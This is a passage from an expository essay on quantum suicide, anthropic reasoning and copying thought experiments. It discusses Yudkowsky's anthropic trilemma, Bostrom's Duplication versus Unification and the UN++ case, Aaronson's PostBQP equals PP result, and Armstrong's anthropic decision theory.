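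The policy applies the lottery scheme to everyone at once, with the absence of a crisis as the prize. A commenter called Yvain imagined ten branches, one of which suffers a major terrorist attack. A week later, CERN fires the machine in that branch and everyone there dies. The people in the other nine are no better off, because they were never going to be attacked.

Suppose the branches have equal weight, and life is worth 50 without an attack and 40 after one. The average is 49 without the policy. With the policy, it is 50 under the survivors-only rule and 45 under the standard rule.

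The policy has a problem even under the survivors-only rule. People in the tenth branch live for a week after the attack, so the rule must count them as successors, and their deaths lower the score to about 45. They would also have to fire the machine themselves, even though a life worth 40 is better than none. Any policy of this kind would face the same problem, because real crises take time to recognise.

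Another commenter, prase, doubted that the machine would be reliable, because after 100 failures one should expect it to fail again. If it fails half the time, firing it after every attack only reduces the attacked branches' share of the surviving weight from 10% to about 5.3%.

Someone might reply that the collider rarely fails, and that we have seen 100 failures only because any success would have killed us. The commenter Z. M. Davis calculated how many failures could make this explanation credible. Davis started with odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly, and assumed that a harmless collider would fail one time in five. If survivors are certain to see a deadly collider fail, each failure multiplies the odds that the collider is deadly by five, and after 13 failures it is about as likely to be deadly as harmless.

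A commenter called simon replied that a collider doesn't become more likely to break down just because it would be fatal if it worked. The chance of a failure is one in five whether or not the collider is dangerous, so no number of failures is evidence of danger. This repeats the dispute about the lone survivor, with humanity in the survivor's place. Yudkowsky said he was using the self-sampling assumption without the self-indication assumption, and that he knew this was wrong but had nothing better. Hanson sided with simon and accepted the self-indication assumption.

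Even if people were certain to see the machine fail, that wouldn't settle whether to fire it. In the comments on his follow-up post, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, Yudkowsky separates what an agent expects to see from how much it values the outcome. His example is an agent that gets a cookie however a coin lands, but is duplicated first if it lands tails. The agent is certain to get a cookie, but can still think tails is twice as good because two people get one. Similarly, Hanson said that even if some version of him were always alive somewhere, he wouldn't want to kill most of the others.

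A shared gamble also removes one of the usual reasons a follower of the rule can have for refusing, concern for the people who would grieve. If everyone dies together, nobody is left to grieve, so the rule may offer no reason to prevent the end of all conscious life, the outcome that worried Papineau. O'Brien's amended rule can avoid this result, but only for agents who want other people to go on living, not just to avoid causing them grief.

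### Is it enough for humanity to survive somewhere?

A believer in many worlds might find a global catastrophe less terrible because humanity would survive in some other branch. This view could mean that survival in at least one branch has special value, or that it is all that matters.

Suppose humanity faces a danger and has time to try only one of two policies, A or B. Exactly one would work, and it is the same one in every branch. Experts give A a 60% chance of being the right one. A government can adopt A in every branch, or it can let a quantum measurement choose, so that some branches get A and others get B.

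| | Chance that humanity survives in some branch | Expected share of the weight in which it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A in every branch | 60% | 60% |
| A in half the weight, B in the other half | 100% | 50% |
| A in 99.9999% of the weight, B in the rest | 100% | 59.99998% |

Someone who values survival in proportion to branch weight chooses A in every branch. Someone who cares only that humanity survives in some branch wants a quantum measurement to decide. That person has no preference between the last two rows, even though the even split lowers the expected surviving weight by almost ten percentage points.

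A person could also value weight but give a little extra value to survival somewhere, perhaps so that human knowledge and art don't vanish completely. This person would choose the last row, which guarantees survival somewhere while giving up almost nothing. That preference seems reasonable, and it resembles the wish in Dai's vaccine case that at least one copy gets a working vaccine.

The preference becomes hard to defend when it is the only thing a person values. Such a person would see no benefit in increasing the surviving weight from a millionth of the total to all of it. They would also have no reason to prevent a danger that depended on quantum chance, because some branch would escape it anyway. The people who die in the other branches gain nothing from that escape. Similarly, few people would think a nuclear war here mattered less because duplicates of humanity existed on distant planets,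 as in Mallah's example.

Miller and Turchin ask whether an agent that is certain to survive can predict how it will survive, and they apply the question to AI. In their thought experiment, an agent lives through the night only if it has guessed a digit of π correctly, which has a 10% chance, or if seven quantum coins all land heads, which has a 1 in 128 chance. Correct guesses account for about 93% of the weight of the surviving branches, so an agent certain of surviving might conclude before going to sleep that its guess is probably right, which seems absurd. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity is in a similar position, since they will survive only if they are wrong about the danger or humanity is extremely lucky. Miller and Turchin take seriously the idea that events which improve one's chances, such as a conflict over Taiwan that slows AI development, might be more likely for this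 reason. One commenter objected that the agent's chance of surviving the night is simply low, so it should not be confident of waking up. Nesov argued that once we know which branches exist, there is no further fact about quantum immortality to discover, only a decision about how to weigh the consequences across them. Turchin suggests that an agent could follow each path separately, and would then still expect its guess to be wrong and the coins to save it. A follow-up post, *Quantum immortality and AI risk*, points out that the reasoning concerns only one observer's survival, so it is compatible with AI killing everyone else.

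## Can copying or computation do the same work without a death?

In the lottery scheme, winners make up a larger share of the agent's living successors because the losers die. Their share would also rise if the agent multiplied the winners. Let w be the total weight of the winning branches, and suppose that each winning branch contains n successors and each losing branch contains m:

winners' share of successors = (w × n) ÷ ((w × n) + ((1 − w) × m))

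With an ordinary ticket, n and m are both 1 and the share is w. Quantum suicide sets m to 0, so the share becomes 1. An agent able to copy itself could instead keep m at 1 and make n very large, so that almost all of its successors would be winners, but w is the same in all three cases.

### A trillion winners for ten seconds

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a conscious computer program that buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, at odds of a billion to one against, and suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket loses, the program wakes up. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to experience winning. It then suspends the copies, merges them into one program and restarts it. The copies are identical, so none of them notices the merger.

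Multiplying weights by numbers of copies gives these results:

| | Winners (weight × copies) | Losers (weight × copies) | Winners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds after waking | 1,000 | about 1 | 99.9% |
| Fifteen seconds after waking | 0.000000001 | about 1 | 0.0000001% |

If the agent should expect experiences in proportion to these totals, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it will see itself win, but ten seconds later they are a billion to one that it has lost. Yudkowsky listed five responses and was not satisfied with any.

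The agent could accept that the scheme works, which would mean that anyone with spare computing power could steer their own experience into a chosen branch. Yudkowsky compares this to having psychic powers. Other people could not detect it, because they would still almost always see the agent lose.

Yudkowsky put the problem to Bostrom, who suggested that the agent should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This matches the table but breaks an ordinary rule of probability. An agent that has seen itself win will almost certainly still be a winner ten seconds later, and one that has seen itself lose will almost certainly still be a loser. The probability of being a winner at fifteen seconds should therefore be about (0.999 × 1) + (0.001 × 0), or 99.9%, rather than one in a billion.

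A more radical response is to deny that anyone has a personal future. On this view, there are only different people at different times, some of whom resemble each other, and no fact about which of them "I" will be. This removes the puzzle, along with any special reason to avoid one's own pain tomorrow. Yudkowsky couldn't believe that ordinary selfishness is incoherent.

The agent could instead deny that a trillion identical copies have more experience than one. But in a large enough universe, brains with false memories will form somewhere by chance, and we normally dismiss the idea that we are such brains because they are so rare. If the number of copies doesn't matter, we can't dismiss it for that reason. Denying this may also fail to block the scheme, because each copy could see a slightly different scene for a few seconds, giving a trillion different experiences, and then forget the difference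 and merge with the others.

Yudkowsky's last response is that quantum branching gives nobody these powers. Splitting the winning branch into a trillion branches, or merging them again, would leave their total weight at one in a billion. But he couldn't see what would make a similar rule hold for computer processors, which people can add or remove as they like.

Part of the puzzle comes from confusing two questions. After the draw, a copy that has woken up but hasn't yet looked at the screen can ask whether it is probably a winner, and if copies count, it probably is. Before the draw, the program can ask what will happen to it. The answer can be that it has a one in a billion chance of becoming a trillion winners, which doesn't imply that it has a 99.9% chance of becoming one of them.

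Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked whether someone who expects to be tortured in an hour should spend that hour making as many copies of themselves as possible, none of whom will be tortured. The copies would reduce the victim's share of all the successors, as deaths among the losers reduce the losers' share in the lottery. But one person would still be tortured for just as long, so the copies would not help someone who wanted less torture.

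### Does a duplicate add any experience?

Unlike quantum suicide, the copying scheme may add something of value if each copy has its own experience. A trillion copies awake for ten seconds would have about 317,000 years of experience between them. Multiplied by the winning weight, that is nearly three hours of enjoying a win.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two streams of experience or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication.

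One argument against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to avoid doing it. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because the same experience would exist whatever they did.

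Bostrom's other main argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. We trust our reading because far more observers get the right result than the wrong one. Unification counts all identical experiences as one, so the right result would no longer be more common and our reading would give us no evidence about the temperature.

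The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was the opposing one, held by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined swapping two identical brains piece by piece. You never seem to move across the room, but by the end all the matter of your brain has moved, so he concluded that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is where, and that there can still be two streams of experience throughout.

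If Unification were true, the death of one of two exact duplicates would remove no experience as long as the other continued in the same state. This doesn't support the lottery scheme, because the losers who die are not duplicates of the winners who survive. The losers would have led ordinary lives instead of rich ones. A defender could reply that the same ordinary lives exist elsewhere in an infinite universe. By that reasoning, no death anywhere would remove any experience, which is the kind of conclusion that led Bostrom to reject Unification.

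Bostrom also considers cases between one stream and two. He imagines splitting every component of a conscious computer lengthwise and gradually insulating the halves from each other until they are separate machines. He argues that if the insulation is unreliable, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. Mallah's view that consciousness comes in amounts therefore isn't absurd in itself. But Bostrom's fractions come from how a machine is built, and they don't establish that branch weight has the same effect.

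### Adam's deer and the world government

An agent can also try to influence chance by creating people who are not its copies. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001), Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam would rather not go hunting, so he and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which has a one in 10,000 chance.

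Suppose that there will be two billion people in all if they have a child. Under the self-sampling assumption, Adam should reason as if he were a random member of everyone who will ever live. If the deer comes, he and Eve are the only people there will ever be, so he was certain to be one of the first two. Otherwise, his chance of being one of the first two was one in a billion. The odds in favour of the deer are then:

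(0.0001 × 1) ÷ (0.9999 × 0.000000001) = about 100,000 to 1

Yudkowsky's program creates extra observers if it reaches its goal, but Adam creates them if he misses his. Adam does the opposite because he already knows that he is one of the first two people. A person is much more likely to be one of the first two in a small population than in a large one, so Adam's knowledge counts against his missing the goal and creating a large population.

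Bostrom accepts that Adam would be reasoning correctly from the self-sampling assumption, but he denies that Adam has any power over deer. Someone outside the story who knew the same facts about the world would still put the chance of a deer coming at one in 10,000. If the first humans had really tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam's intention is a sign that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it.

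Adam and Eve's position is unique, but in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his later book, Bostrom repeats a case that could arise. In the year 2100, an all-powerful world government called UN++ learns that dangerous gamma-ray bursts in a possible series each have a 90% chance of occurring soon nearby. It resolves that for every burst that happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live by a factor m. With one possible burst and an m of 1,000, the same calculation reduces its probability from 90% to about 0.9%.

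Bostrom argues that it doesn't follow that we have the power to bring about a quiet sky from two premises: that we could adopt the plan, and that if we adopted it we would have brought about a quiet sky. We may be able to produce a sign of a quiet sky without being able to cause one. We can accept both premises and still believe that, if we never adopt the plan, the bursts would have happened even if we had adopted it.

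Decision theories that treat an act as good if it is a sign of good outcomes recommend that UN++ adopt the plan, provided a burst would be bad enough. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, rejects the plan if the link to the bursts isn't causal. If a long enough run of coincidences would amount to causation, UN++ gets the odd advice to do whatever it already expects to do. Bostrom thinks we should consider it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be in this position. But he still finds the remaining consequences strange enough to look for a more general theory, in which an observer doesn't always have to treat itself as a random member of the same group.

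The self-indication assumption removes the effect, because the extra weight it gives to a larger population exactly cancels the lower chance of being early in it. Many worlds also removes it if the randomness is quantum. In another of Bostrom's cases, Joe, a lone scientist, builds a device that outputs a random digit and a machine that makes 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is zero. The self-sampling assumption raises Joe's probability for zero from 10% to about 99.9%. Bostrom stipulates that many worlds is false. If it were true, every digit would come up in some branch, and Joe would know how many clones each branch would contain. Being the first person would then give him no evidence about the digit, and zero would keep its weight of 10%.

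### Guess, then keep only the right answers

Computer scientists study a version of the strategy, called post-selection, in which nobody has to die or make copies. It means discarding every run of a computation that doesn't end in a chosen result. Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004), gives the example of a long logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. To find values that make the whole formula true, a computer guesses at random and keeps only the runs in which the guess works.

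With 40 variables there are 2⁴⁰ possible guesses, or about 1.1 trillion. If one of them is right and a quantum source makes the guess, people in branches with about a trillionth of the total weight find the answer on the first try. An ordinary computer checking a billion guesses a second would need at most about 18 minutes, so quantum guessing gains little. With 100 variables the computer could need 40 trillion years, while people in the lucky branches would still need only one guess.

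Aaronson asked which problems a quantum computer could solve efficiently if it could also post-select. He called this class PostBQP and proved that it equals PP, a class that computer scientists had already studied for decades. A typical PP problem is to decide whether at least half of the ways of setting a formula's variables to true or false make the formula true. This looks much harder than finding a single setting that works. With 40 variables, the answer can depend on whether 549,755,813,888 settings work or one fewer, a difference that random sampling would almost never detect.

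The proof turns that question into one about a single quantum bit, or qubit. Let n be the number of variables and s the number of guesses that work.

1. Prepare a superposition of all 2ⁿ guesses, each paired with a bit that records whether it works.
2. Recombine the guesses and post-select on a particular result. This leaves one qubit whose amplitudes for 0 and 1 are in the ratio (2ⁿ − s) to s.
3. Combine that qubit with another and post-select again. The amplitudes of the remaining qubit are in the ratio s to a chosen multiple of (2ⁿ − 2s).
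4. Repeat with different multiples. If fewer than half the guesses work, (2ⁿ − 2s) is positive, and some multiple makes the two amplitudes nearly equal. If at least half work, it is zero or negative, and no multiple does.

Measurements can tell these cases apart. The whole procedure takes n(2n + 1) repetitions for n variables, or 3,240 for 40 variables. In the other direction, Aaronson showed that PP contains every problem a post-selecting quantum computer could solve, so the two classes are the same.

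He wanted to know why quantum mechanics has the rules it does. If probabilities followed some power of the amplitude other than the square, computers could imitate post-selection and solve PP problems efficiently. He suggests that if we find that much computing power implausible, the result may help explain why the Born rule uses squares.

The theorem doesn't provide a method, because it counts only the steps in the runs that are kept. *Computational Complexity of Some Quantum Theories in 1+1 Dimensions* (2015) describes post-selection as "free retries" and notes that the chance of success can be exponentially small. A laboratory would have to carry out the discarded runs too, and guessing at random would take about 1.1 trillion runs, on average, to solve the 40-variable problem. If the device that checks the guesses also accepts one in a billion wrong guesses, wrong answers will outnumber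 the right one by about 1,100 to 1 among the runs that are kept.

In his doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (2004), Aaronson gave the name "anthropic computing" to making one's own existence more likely if a computer produces the desired output. An agent that tied its survival to a right answer could count the failed attempts as no loss only if it already ignored the branches where it dies, and the theorem gives it no reason to ignore them. Copying doesn't help either. Making a trillion brief copies of itself in the branch with the right answer would give the agent nearly even odds of seeing that answer, but the branch would still have only about a trillionth of the total weight.

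### What should all the copies do?

After years of work on these puzzles, Dai concluded that agents that can copy and merge themselves shouldn't use probabilities of "being" a particular copy to make decisions. Armstrong (2017) developed a theory of this kind in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Identical copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so each can consider what would happen if they all chose a certain way. The theory gives each possible world its ordinary probability and assigns no probability to being a particular copy.

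Armstrong's main example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The problem is to find the highest price, x, that she should pay for each coupon.

If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, tails counts twice because she buys two coupons. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, which is positive if x is below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x, which is positive if x is below £1/2. These limits are the most that thirders and halfers would pay, respectively, but here the difference comes from her values, not her beliefs about the coin. A selfish Beauty might accept either limit, depending on how she defines selfishness.

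Armstrong's theory uses "self-confirming linkings" to cover agents that aren't identical. These are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related, and they come true if all the agents hold them. A causal decision theorist can object that one copy's choice doesn't cause another's. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow his theory can make gains that others miss, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

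Yudkowsky's lottery works the same way. Suppose each program can buy a coupon before looking at the screen, that the coupon pays £1 if the ticket won, and that the program enjoys any gain immediately.

| Highest price for the coupon | Five seconds after waking | Fifteen seconds after waking |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that adds up its copies' gains | £0.999 | £0.000000001 |
| An agent that averages its copies' gains | £0.000000001 | £0.000000001 |

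An agent that adds up the gains pays nearly £1 at five seconds, because a trillion copies collect if the ticket won. At fifteen seconds only one program can collect, so the agent will pay far less. Bostrom suggested this pattern, but it no longer conflicts with the rules of probability, because the agent gives winning a probability of one in a billion throughout. An agent that averages the gains never sees any advantage in having copies. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) reaches a similar result for an agent with a mixture of personal and averaging values. Such an agent wouldn't give up a chocolate bar now so that one winning copy could have two.

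An agent's values can also make it act as though it held a particular belief about the future. Armstrong considers an agent that wants the highest average welfare and must choose between two coupons. One pays if an event that would save humanity occurs, and the other pays if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. The agent chooses the second because it prefers to be paid when there may be fewer people to average over, but it looks as though it expects extinction. Armstrong leaves UN++ to a later paper, but his method would start from a 90% chance of each burst, and nothing in the plan would change that figure.

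In quantum suicide, the method's ordinary probabilities are the branch weights. A survivor who hasn't looked at the result should pay any price below £1 for a coupon that pays £1 if the agent has reached its goal, since in the ideal case only successful versions are alive to buy one. But the agent decides whether to accept the scheme before it runs, and that decision also affects the branches where nobody survives to buy a coupon. Under the theory, the agent decides how to value those branches, but they count at their full weight, as they do under the standard rule. In the base example, the agent reaches its goal in branches with one-millionth of the total weight, whether or not it accepts the scheme.
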